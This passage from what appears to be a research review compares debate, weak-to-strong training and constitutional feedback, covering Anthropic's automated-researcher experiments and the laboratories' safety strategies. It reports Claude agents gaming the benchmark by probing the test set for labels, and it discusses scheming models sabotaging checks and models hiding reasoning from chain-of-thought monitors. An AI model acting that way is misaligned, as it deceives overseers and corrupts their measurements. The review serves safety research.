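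*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines critique and weak-to-strong training in a single step. A weak model criticises the strong model's answers without giving a label, a verdict or the correct answer. A frozen copy of the strong model reads each critique, and the strong model trains to behave like that copy without seeing the critique. The aim is for the strong model to keep the benefit once the critic is gone. An experiment can't compare neither part, each part alone, and both, because without the critique the strong model would be identical to its frozen copy and would have nothing to learn.

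### The baselines in Anthropic's experiment

The baselines for Wen and colleagues' Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher came closer to the four-cell design, but used critiques instead of debate. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the gap in performance was large, the small model still did better than guessing, and a training run took less than two hours.

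The three tasks were chat, mathematics and coding. In chat, the models predicted which of two answers people preferred. In mathematics and coding, they judged whether a solution was correct. Each task had one test set like the training data and another from a different or harder source. The second mathematics set, for example, used problems from the AIME competition.

The four earlier methods that two of the researchers tuned were:

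- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the weak supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own predictions and needs no weak labels
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak supervisor

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) treats unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. That makes it a valuable control, because if a student does as well without the weak supervisor, a combination that includes one has gained nothing from it. The paper also tried prompting the strong model.

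Training on all the labels corresponds to *P*, training on the confident ones to *T*, and critic training roughly to *D*. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23, and Wen and colleagues say that most baselines got about 0.2. They report critic training's score only in a chart, but it can't have been above 0.23. So seven days of tuning produced no sign that critiques were much better than the alternatives.

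This is a harsh test of critiques, because a model with half a billion parameters may not understand them. Wen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on models this small but might work on more capable ones. They describe critic training in one line and don't say whether the student then trains on the labels that the critiques improved.

The combination missing here is critic training followed by training on confident labels only. This would be Radhakrishnan's protocol of critique-assisted ratings and a confidence filter, with a weak model as the rater. The experiment would be fairly small. Four conditions, five seeds and three tasks make 60 student runs, or under 120 hours of training, plus the time to train the critic. Wen and colleagues have released the data, the baselines and the test environment.

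### Two methods the agents found

The nine Claude agents took a different route. Four of the methods they found, all scoring below their best of 0.97, show where the gains came from:

| Method | PGR on chat | What it uses besides the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training on confident examples first, then on everything | 0.68 | Nothing but the supervisor's confidence |
| Keeping the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representations | 0.75 | The strong model's internal representations |
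| Posterior labels | 0.78 | The strong model's opinions before training |
| Consistency probe with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | The strong model's internal states and the consistency of its answers |

The consistency method relies on the fact that a preference shouldn't depend on the order of the answers. If answer A is better than answer B when A comes first, it is still better when B comes first. The method works as follows:

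1. It shows the strong model each pair in both orders and looks for a direction in the model's internal activations that gives opposite verdicts when the order changes. This search uses no labels. It can't tell which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
2. It compares the probe's verdict with the weak label for each example. Examples on which they agree appear more often in the training data, and those on which they disagree appear much less often.
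3. It trains the student once through this data on the weak labels.
4. It makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves towards the changes that make the student's answers both confident and consistent. This is the evolution strategy, and it uses no labels either.
5. It repeats everything with 16 seeds and averages the students' predictions, leaving out the extremes.

The score in the fourth step is an average over examples of

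$$\left(1 - |p - (1 - p')|\right)\cdot|2p - 1|$$

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the first answer shown, and *p′* is the probability it gives to the first answer shown after the two answers swap places. A student that gives A 0.9 when A comes first, and B 0.1 when B comes first, scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The formula rewards confident, consistent answers whether or not they are right, so the weak labels have to steer the student toward correct answers first.

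The posterior method uses the strong model's own prediction as a prior and updates it on the weak label by Bayes' rule. The prior comes from having the untrained strong model compare each pair under several prompts and in both orders. The method also groups examples by the weak supervisor's confidence, the consistency of the strong model's predictions and whether the two agree, then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong in each group.

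Suppose the strong model thinks A is better with probability 0.7 and the weak label favours B. If the supervisor is unreliable on such examples, and says B 60% of the time when B is better but also 40% of the time when A is better, the probability that A is better becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = 0.61$$

The new label still favours A. If the supervisor is reliable, picking B 90% of the time when B is better and 10% of the time when A is better, the probability that A is better falls to 0.21 and the new label favours B. The student trains on these labels, and its predictions improve the estimate of the supervisor's errors. This cycle runs twice.

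Both methods combine weak labels with the strong model's own signals. Training on weak labels alone and unsupervised elicitation alone each scored at most 0.23. The combinations scored 0.78 and 0.93, far more than the two separate scores added together. Taken at face value, this is a large positive interaction.

But the comparison isn't fair, because two people tuned the single methods for a week, while the agents spent 800 hours on their own methods. Tuning can matter a lot. The method that starts with confident examples uses the same information as the researchers' baseline of confident labels, yet it scored 0.68 and the baseline scored no more than 0.23. Tuning doesn't explain the whole difference, since the method eventually trains on all the data and the baseline doesn't. But if an agent had been asked to improve the single methods, it might have found much better versions of them.

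Adding more parts doesn't seem to explain the agents' progress either. Wen and colleagues measured each method's complexity by code length and by a rating from Claude. Complexity rose along with PGR early on, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. They report that the agents usually tested components separately and removed those that didn't help. These tests would be the best evidence on whether the combination or one strong part produced the gain, but the published account includes only the final scores.

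### How far the agents' results carry

The agents' best method carried over well to mathematics and less well to coding, where its PGR was still about double the best human-tuned score. Anthropic reports that another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code. That description fits posterior labelling, which uses the strong model's prediction when the supervisor looks unreliable. A poor prediction can then replace a correct weak label.

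Accounts differ on which method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, a result within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) calls it the winning one. Wen and colleagues identify it as posterior labelling, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If they are right, the trial tested only one of the weaker leading methods, and nobody knows how the methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97 would do in production.

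The trial failed because Sonnet 4's base model gave two competing answers nearly equal probability. When the starting probability is near 0.5, Bayes' rule returns little more than the weak label with its confidence adjusted. Wen and colleagues think a better way of asking might help, since they had the model answer with just A or B, without reasoning first.

The strong model's signals can also track something other than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a consistency probe of the same general type on harder data. Some tests added a feature unrelated to correctness, such as extra exclamation marks or a character who agreed with one solution. In others, nearly all the training examples had the same correct label, or some questions had no definite answer. No technique it tested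 did reliably well.

One study compared a probe trained only on consistency, a probe trained only on easy labelled examples, and a probe trained on a weighted sum of both objectives. The researchers hoped that consistency would find the concepts that mattered in the hard data and that the easy labels would rule out the wrong ones. The combination sometimes did better than other methods, but it only partly overcame the difficulties. Averaging several probes also helped only in some cases. It avoided confusing truth with political leaning on one set of public statements, but failed on a comparable set of online comments.

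The study didn't include weak-to-strong training, so it is only indirect evidence about the agents' methods. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, points out a danger that applies to the agents' methods too. Developers would use these methods where they have no correct labels, so a failure could go unnoticed. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the weak labels determine which end of the probe means "better", but developers can't use them to detect that the probe has found the wrong concept if the supervisor favours that concept too.

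The agents' scores are probably somewhat inflated as well. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were also using the test set to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, picked the student that scored highest, and used it to train the next one. If runs of the same method varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 in PGR, the best of ten runs would score about 0.08 above the average by chance.

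Other tricks bypassed the weak supervisor. One agent changed its prediction on a single question, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from the change in PGR. Others sorted code solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often, or ran the code to see if it worked. No practical limit on submissions stopped this, because the agents used their submissions more carefully. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

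Agents searching for the missing debate cell would have the same incentives, so researchers would need to compare the four results on data the agents never touched. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets and having agents work on several at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up on problems such as deception and sycophancy, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve several safety benchmarks together while largely preserving the model's general ability. Similarly, scoring the method in each of the four cells on all three tasks would make it harder for a trick that works on one task to pass as a successful combination.

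## Shared errors and deceptive models

Debate, critiques and ensembles all aim to make labels more accurate, on the assumption that more accurate labels produce a better student. This assumption can fail because students copy systematic mistakes more readily than random ones.

### How better labels can produce a worse student

Suppose a weak supervisor labels 100 answers to medical questions and gets 30 wrong. The errors are spread across topics, so most labels on each topic are still right, and a student trained on these labels scores 88 on 100 new questions. Developers then add debate, which reduces the number of wrong labels to 20. But all 20 are about antibiotics, because one debater persuades the judge every time that antibiotics cure flu. The student learns this misconception and misses the 20 antibiotic questions in the new set, so its score falls to 80 even though its training labels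 are more accurate.

A student can average out independent label errors but not shared ones. If it in effect takes a majority vote over 15 labels on the same point, and each label is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 95% of the time. If one cause makes all 15 labels right or wrong together, the majority is no more accurate than a single label, and more labels of this kind only make the student more confident in any mistake.

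A student may still resist a systematic mistake in its training labels if it knows better from pretraining. It is less likely to do so when the labels come from a debate between copies of itself. The opposing copy will expose many false arguments, but some will survive because it can't refute them, and a student with the same knowledge is unlikely to correct the resulting mistakes. Other mistakes survive because the judge failed to follow a good refutation, and the student has a better chance of correcting those. No known study has measured how common each kind is among the mistakes left after debate.

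### Ensembles without debate

Sang and colleagues found a small case, without debate, in which better labels came with worse students. They built two ensembles from GPT-2 medium and trained larger GPT-2 models on the pooled labels for science questions. One ensemble had seven copies of the model, each trained on a separate bootstrap sample of 10,000 examples, drawn at random with repeats allowed. The other had 13 classifiers, each using a different internal layer of the model.

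| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | Student: GPT-2 large | Student: GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2 medium | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven copies, bootstrap samples | 71.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Thirteen layers combined | 71.9% | 72.1% | 73.1% |

Combining layers produced more accurate labels than bootstrap sampling, but both students did better when trained on the bootstrap labels. Sang and colleagues suggest that bootstrap sampling kept the weak models more diverse. Consistent with this, pooled accuracy rose as each copy's training sample grew from 4,000 to 7,000 examples, then levelled off or fell slightly, which they attribute to too much overlap between the samples.

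These differences are too small to settle the matter. The layer ensemble's lead in label accuracy amounts to 10 items in a test of 2,000, and the students' losses amount to 12 and 14. A single GPT-2 small model scored 66.1% in one experiment and 68.5% in another that they describe as having the same set-up. That 2.4-point difference is almost as large as the 2.8-point gain from pooling 17 copies of the model. They didn't measure how much the weak models' mistakes overlapped, so the role of diversity remains a guess.

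They also tried boosting, which trains weak models one after another, focusing each new one on the errors of those before it. Gradient boosting raised label accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5%, but the largest student's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.9%. AdaBoost, an older version of the technique, barely changed the labels, and the same student's accuracy fell to 67.6%. By the third round, AdaBoost's newest model scored only 52%, close to guessing.

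### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap directly. They started from an existing measure called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Error consistency counts only the agreement beyond that:

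$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A *k* of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

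They then ran weak-to-strong training, using the confidence loss, with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, since the supervisors had already trained on the tasks and a supervisor that is much more accurate than its student will also differ from it. After controlling for this gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

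| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the strong ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

The last row shows that the strong ceiling can be exceeded, because the weak supervisor answers some questions correctly that the strong model gets wrong even after training on correct labels. The average student recovered 46% of the gap to the usual ceiling and 33% of the gap to the higher one.

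Goel and colleagues also split the test questions by which model got them right. Students scored 71.9% on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling model got right, which must come from what the strong model already knew. They scored 42.2% on questions that the supervisor got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passing from supervisor to student. Some of that 42.2% may be luck, since a second strong model trained on correct labels would also get a few of those questions right.

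Debate could reduce this transfer of knowledge. The strong model's arguments shape the labels, which moves the assisted supervisor's opinions closer to the student's. If the judge mostly adopts the critic's view, as judges in the proposer-critic experiments often seemed to, the student trains largely on its own opinions. The labels become more accurate but the supervisor has less to add, and either effect could be larger. Researchers could use Goel and colleagues' measure to check how similar debate-assisted labels are to the untrained student's answers. Applying it to the arguments would be harder because it works on multiple-choice answers, not free text.

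Similarity also affects model judges. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The proposer-critic experiments always paired judges with debaters from the same developer, so the judges may have shared some of the debaters' blind spots.

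Using a model from another developer may not help for long. Among 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this. They observed the trend in open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, and all of these results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the smaller gains, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

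### The cost of removing wrong labels

Developers could respond to systematic errors by discarding doubtful labels, but those labels tend to belong to the questions from which the student would learn most. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* describes an experiment in which a weak model answered each math problem ten times and researchers kept only the problems on which enough of the answers agreed. Stricter thresholds always gave more accurate labels, but beyond a certain point the student performed worse.

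The filter had tended to remove the harder problems. On a five-level scale, average difficulty fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 when all ten answers had to agree. Some topics also became less common. Counting and probability, for example, fell from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%.

To recover the discarded problems, the researchers trained the strong model on the filtered set, had it answer those problems, and added back the ones where its answers agreed with each other. With Llama 3 models on grade-school mathematics, a student trained on all the weak labels scored 75.2%, one trained on the filtered labels scored 80.3%, and one trained with the recovered problems added scored 81.5%. The strong ceiling was 80.4%. When the researchers added the strong model's answers without checking for agreement, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.2 points.

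These results use the best threshold for each task, and those thresholds varied a lot. A developer with no correct answers would have to guess the threshold. The agreement check also can't detect a mistake that the strong model makes consistently, because ten samples from the same model would repeat it. Recovering hard problems this way restores variety in the questions, but it makes the labels depend more on the strong model's own answers.

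### Human labellers who trust the model

People can adopt a model's mistakes by deferring to it. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which 192 people judged difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Participants knew the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers, as in a very short debate, before chatting freely with it.

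The arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. That improvement may still be useful for supervision. A labeller who always agreed with this model would produce labels that are 75% accurate but repeat all of its mistakes, so a student copied from the model would learn nothing from them. If arguments for both sides help labellers avoid some of these mistakes, they could improve training even without raising average accuracy. The researchers didn't train a student to test this.

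In their second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and checked them online. Half also received research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers after the research, including the wrong ones. Confidence filters like those Radhakrishnan proposed for critique-assisted ratings would be unreliable with labels like these, because they would keep the mistakes that people had become confident in.

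The researchers also reanalysed data from a more optimistic 2022 experiment, in which people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who continued past one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by using their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. This works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so the benefit should shrink as models improve.

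### Learning from a judge who is sometimes wrong

According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a few bad verdicts can do more damage than their number suggests. Earlier theory mostly studied how debaters should argue before a judge whose behaviour they already know, but in training they have to learn that behaviour from verdicts. In the paper's model, questions arrive one at a time and a proposer answers yes or no. The proposer and a responder exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct answer. Success is measured by how many wrong answers the proposer gives in total.

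Let *d* be the lowest limit on mistakes that any fixed strategy can guarantee when the judge is reliable, and *k* the number of corrupted verdicts. For every *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem on which any learner makes mistakes in proportion to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 10, 100 corrupted verdicts could therefore cause about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess unless the feedback is corrupted, the total would be about 100 plus a term that grows more slowly. They prove that cooperating debaters can keep the expected total below 16*dk*.

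One of their examples shows how this happens. The correct answer is the same for every question, and the debaters have to find out whether it is yes or no. Each debater has two possible arguments, so there are four pairs, and the judge reaches the right verdict for three of them. The misleading pair varies from question to question. With a judge that follows this rule, the debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes, however many questions they face. Now suppose that a third of the verdicts always favour the wrong answer. If the debaters choose arguments at random, the verdict is right in

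$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

of cases, which tells them nothing. Over 300 questions with 100 corrupted verdicts, they would make about 150 mistakes.

The results apply to worst cases and to debaters who start without knowing the answers. A pretrained model often does know the answer, so it may depend less on each verdict. But judges in debate experiments are often wrong, and Lechner and colleagues advise caution with any judge that isn't fully reliable.

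They also show that having debaters oppose each other isn't always the best use of a judge. If the responder's goal is to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, all its strategies are equally good, because a proposer who is right and argues well can win every time. The responder may then let a false answer through, and the proposer has no reason to change it. Penalising the responder only for debates it could have won fixes this. But in one constructed case, opposing debaters with the improved goal could still be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake.

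That case depends on how the goal is defined. On all but one of its questions, the proposer can't predict which argument will work, so it can guarantee only that it loses no more than half its debates on average. It still meets that guarantee if it keeps guessing on the remaining question, even though it could have learned the answer from one verdict. A real training process would probably not reward this guessing. The result does fit the finding in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that the weakest judges did better when models worked through a disagreement together. But cooperation assumes that both debaters are trying to lead the judge to the truth.

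### When the strong model is scheming

A scheming model could deliberately fail several checks for the same reason, whereas an honest model's shared mistakes are accidental. In many combinations, one model fills several roles. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, copies of Qwen-14B wrote the debates and then became the student, and in one of Leike's procedures, the agent also assists the people who inspect its work. This makes sense if the model is cooperative, because the strongest model knows the most.

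Suppose a debate misses one in ten harmful answers, and a later check on the trained student also misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, one harmful answer in 100 gets past both. If both checks rely on copies of a model that holds back for the same reason each time, up to one in ten gets past both. Goel and colleagues make a related point about safety measures in general: combining them gives more protection only if they work in different ways. Their example is unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Its developers proposed it as a complement to training models to refuse harmful requests, but later work found that the two methods work in similar ways.

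Debate partly addresses this problem because each copy is rewarded for exposing the other. This protects the judge only if training has made the copies compete, which is why Buhl and colleagues' safety case needs an exploration guarantee. Developers could also take the debaters from a separately trained model, but they would then have to use a weaker model or train two strong ones.

Unlike debate, weak-to-strong training has no opponent. When developers take Leike's "leap of faith", they might have evidence from other settings, and very expensive evaluations might confirm a few answers. But a superhuman model would probably understand which answers nobody can check, and Leike calls this a "particularly natural point for models to turn on us."

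For scheming models, Radhakrishnan proposes a second test alongside his accuracy test, because a scheming model might recognise the accuracy test's questions and answer them honestly. In the second test, a red team supplies copies of the strong model that try to undermine the protocol, and the protocol's designers have to show that it still works with those copies.

His doubts about using weak-to-strong techniques on such models come partly from this test, which may be too harsh, though he thinks the problem "isn't fatal". Some weak-to-strong techniques read the model's internal states, so the red team must be free to alter those states, probably more than a real scheming model could. The test also assumes that researchers will learn little about how training shapes a model's behaviour, which is largely what weak-to-strong research aims to find out. Developers could weigh the results from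 both tests according to how likely they think scheming is.

A commenter on Radhakrishnan's post is more pessimistic and expects that no weak-to-strong technique can do well on the red-team test, but that some scalable oversight techniques will. On this view, oversight is the more reliable response to models that subvert their supervision when they expect not to be caught. Radhakrishnan's objection partly answers this, since a technique that fails an unrealistically hard test could still work in practice. But the objection is not evidence that the technique would work.

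The commenter's argument matters for the order in which developers apply the methods. If debate produces the labels and weak-to-strong training comes last, the finished model's behaviour on uncheckable questions still depends on how well it generalizes, however good the debates were. If developers use weak-to-strong training only to build a second evaluator and it fails, they lose one check but keep their main supervision.

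Another commenter suggests that a strong student could help correct its supervisor. A student that is unsure what its supervisor wants would design simple test cases that the supervisor can label well, then update its beliefs based on the answers. If it noticed that the supervisor prefers answers containing subtle flattery, it could use debate or a constitution to identify the preference as a mistake and stop flattering. This would address the systematic errors that ordinary fine-tuning copies. The approach requires a student that reports its supervisor's weaknesses instead of exploiting them, so it offers no protection against a scheming model.

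## Whether combining the methods settles the disagreement between laboratories

People usually associate Google DeepMind with debate, OpenAI with weak-to-strong training and Anthropic with constitutional feedback. Because researchers can combine the three methods, it is tempting to conclude that the companies have little left to disagree about. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Each laboratory has bet on a method.
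2. The methods act on different stages of supervision.
3. Developers can use methods that act on different stages together.
4. The bets therefore don't conflict.

The history of the methods gives the argument some support. OpenAI introduced debate and weak-to-strong training, then Google DeepMind took up the first and Anthropic the second. People inside or close to the laboratories wrote the main proposals for combining the methods, and Google DeepMind mentions Radhakrishnan's hybrids as one option. Leike wrote *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* in 2023 while at OpenAI. By January 2026 he was at Anthropic, and his *Alignment is not solved* still lists both weak-to-strong generalization and scalable oversight as research areas where PGR can measure progress.

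Leike's remark that the best way to combine the approaches is a matter of "engineering details" is probably the clearest statement of the compatibility view. But he makes it after imagining that either approach works perfectly, in which case it would hardly matter what developers added to it. If both are flawed, the right mixture depends on which flaws are worse, and researchers who use the same techniques can disagree about that.

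### What each company relies on now

The premise that each laboratory has bet on one of the three methods is out of date for OpenAI and only partly true of Anthropic. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes two kinds of alignment training in practical use. In one, an AI grades the model against a written specification or constitution. In the other, developers draw on what the model learned in pretraining, for example by writing training data that brings out its better-behaved side. He mentions neither debate nor weak-to-strong training, although the second approach, like weak-to-strong training, depends on good generalization.

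Pachocki gives a weakness for each. AI grading can fail in situations that training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had been taught. Good behaviour drawn from pretraining can break down when developers later train the model on very hard goals, because the model may learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal.

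Pachocki therefore thinks checking whether alignment training has worked is arguably more important than improving the training. OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking is chain-of-thought monitoring, or reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives the model no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less, partly because models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down. He hopes to combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activations.

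An earlier statement, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes a layered defence in which an incident would occur only if every layer failed. The layers include training on values and instructions, information security and monitoring after release. It also suggests using computation to keep reward models strong relative to the models they train, which is closer to scalable oversight than to weak-to-strong training.

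Anthropic still relies on a constitution, but does much more than have a model apply its principles. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive from its safety roadmap, describes training data and rewards that should agree with the constitution, and possibly human preference labels as well. Automated tests compare the finished model's behaviour with the constitution, and researchers look for further evidence in the model's internals. They also try the tests on models they have deliberately made misaligned, though less extensively than they had planned.

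In the automated tests Leike describes, one AI agent sets up a scenario, such as a threat to shut the model down, and tries to make the model misbehave. A separate judge model grades the exchange. In *Alignment is not solved* he calls these tests the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. He also reports that simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one serious type of misbehaviour by AI agents, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

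Google DeepMind fits its label best. It plans to strengthen human judgement with AI help, train models on that judgement, monitor them in use, restrict what they can access, and finally test whether these steps have worked. For the first step, it expects to work mainly on debate. In this plan, an AI grader with a constitution is one way to approximate expensive judgements at lower cost, and weak-to-strong training is a way to manage without better judgements.

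| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | AI grading against a written specification; data that draws on pretraining | Data and rewards checked against a constitution; human preference labels | Human judgement strengthened by AI, and cheaper graders that approximate it |
| Checking | Mainly chain-of-thought monitoring | Automated behavioural tests and study of the model's internals | Monitoring, computer security and separate tests of the safeguards |
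| Debate | Not among the methods Pachocki names | No sign of recent work on its research blog | Main research focus for improving oversight |
| Weak-to-strong training | Not among the methods Pachocki names | Active research | Less hopeful about relying on it |

The entry on Anthropic's debate research is based on the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. No title or one-line summary on the blog up to July 2026 mentions debate, but the blog doesn't cover all of Anthropic's work.

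All three companies now use or endorse AI graders that apply written rules, so they mostly agree on that. They still have to decide what to add once models do work that people can't judge. Leike calls this problem unsolved. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 applying its scalable oversight research to "hard fuzzy tasks", where there is no clear way to score an answer, and made little progress. Leike's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve.

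Google DeepMind says it chose debate because it is more hopeful about improving human judgement that way than about understanding generalization well enough to depend on it. A working combination of debate and weak-to-strong training would not show whether this belief is right. Leike shares some of the doubt about generalization, since he also dislikes relying on it for questions that nobody can check. The disagreement is therefore about how much to trust each method's main assumption, and it exists within companies as well as between them.

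### Whether the methods fit together

Debate and weak-to-strong training act at different stages, as the argument requires. AI feedback fits this pattern less well. A model's verdict on a debate is AI feedback, and OpenAI's AI grading acts at the same stage as Anthropic's constitutional feedback because the two methods are nearly the same. A method can also act at different stages in different procedures. In Leike's list, a weak-to-strong reward model trains the policy in one procedure and checks it in another.

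Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025) presents better supervision and better generalization as alternatives. The combination it singles out joins learning from weak labels with learning from easy tasks that people can label reliably. Both are kinds of generalization, so combining them would still leave open the choice between better supervision and better generalization.

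Methods used at different stages can usually work together, but a training method can spoil a check. Suppose developers train two debaters and let the judge also read their private reasoning. The judge may catch more lies at first. But the debaters earn their reward by convincing the judge, so training will favour reasoning that looks honest, and OpenAI's monitors will find fewer signs of dishonesty in it.

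Developers could show the judge only the speeches and keep the private reasoning for the monitors. This would help, though Pachocki points out that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. A debate consists almost entirely of such messages. Google DeepMind warns that training a model against its monitor may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. So developers who combine the methods need to decide in advance which signals they will train on and which they will keep for checking.

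### Compatible methods and agreed priorities

Even if the methods fit together perfectly, laboratories' research priorities could still conflict. Two laboratories could agree on every step of a combined protocol but disagree about how much staff, computation and expert time to devote to each.

Few researchers specialize in these methods, so where they work matters. In a 2024 comment on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member put the company's AGI alignment and frontier safety teams at 30 to 50 people, depending on who is included, not counting people who worked on the safety of present products. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 2 to 20 full-time researchers worked on weak-to-strong generalization. If Google DeepMind moved ten people from debate to generalization, the move might affect research on generalization more than any proposal for combining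 the two methods. Anthropic says it would like to see progress in many directions that it lacks the capacity to pursue itself.

Expert time is also limited. If a company can pay for 6,000 hours, it could collect 6,000 debate verdicts at an hour each, or 60,000 labels by having experts compare two answers without a debate, at six minutes each. A developer who trusts debate would choose the verdicts because each one should be more accurate, while one who trusts generalization might choose the labels, expecting the student to correct many of their errors. A combined protocol could use some of each, but the two developers would still want to divide the hours differently.

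Anthropic has stopped routinely running one compatible check because it added too little. The check was a review of a representative sample of the company's post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the check had found nothing its existing reviews weren't catching. A later repeat on a sample of training data also flagged nothing.

This was a sensible reason to stop. The data may have been clean, but the new process may instead have had the same blind spots as the old ones, since Anthropic aimed it at problems that Claude itself could detect. Given the same evidence, a laboratory more worried about shared blind spots might have kept looking and paid for a different kind of check.

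### Who has run the combined experiments

The laboratories have run only some of the direct tests of combining the methods, so doing so is probably not yet an agreed priority. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab ran the two experiments that used debate to label data for weak-to-strong training. Palaestra Research, a smaller group, ran the proposer-critic experiments. Google DeepMind combined debate, its preferred method, with AI feedback by training a model on debate verdicts. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project came from its Fellows programme, which supports outside researchers, and didn't use debate.

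Outside groups can afford to run small experiments, so the laboratories' absence from some of them is weak evidence about their priorities. Stronger evidence would be a laboratory testing a hybrid at full scale and then abandoning it, but none has reported doing so.

Some partial combinations have come close to production. Examples include the rubric-following critics in Google's Gemini 2.5 report and Anthropic's trial of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4, though Anthropic's trial brought no significant gain.

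In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures in a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of the company's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one needed just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

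A weaker model helped train a stronger one, as in weak-to-strong training, but it designed the training data and methods instead of judging the stronger model's answers. The experiment used no debate, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvement would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic used the ordinary procedure for the model it released.

In the statements described so far, no company reports releasing a model trained on debate labels with a weak-to-strong technique, though companies could be using this combination without publishing it. Anthropic, for example, allows itself to train on additional unpublished guidelines and data, as long as they agree with its constitution.

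### When the judge and the reward model disagree

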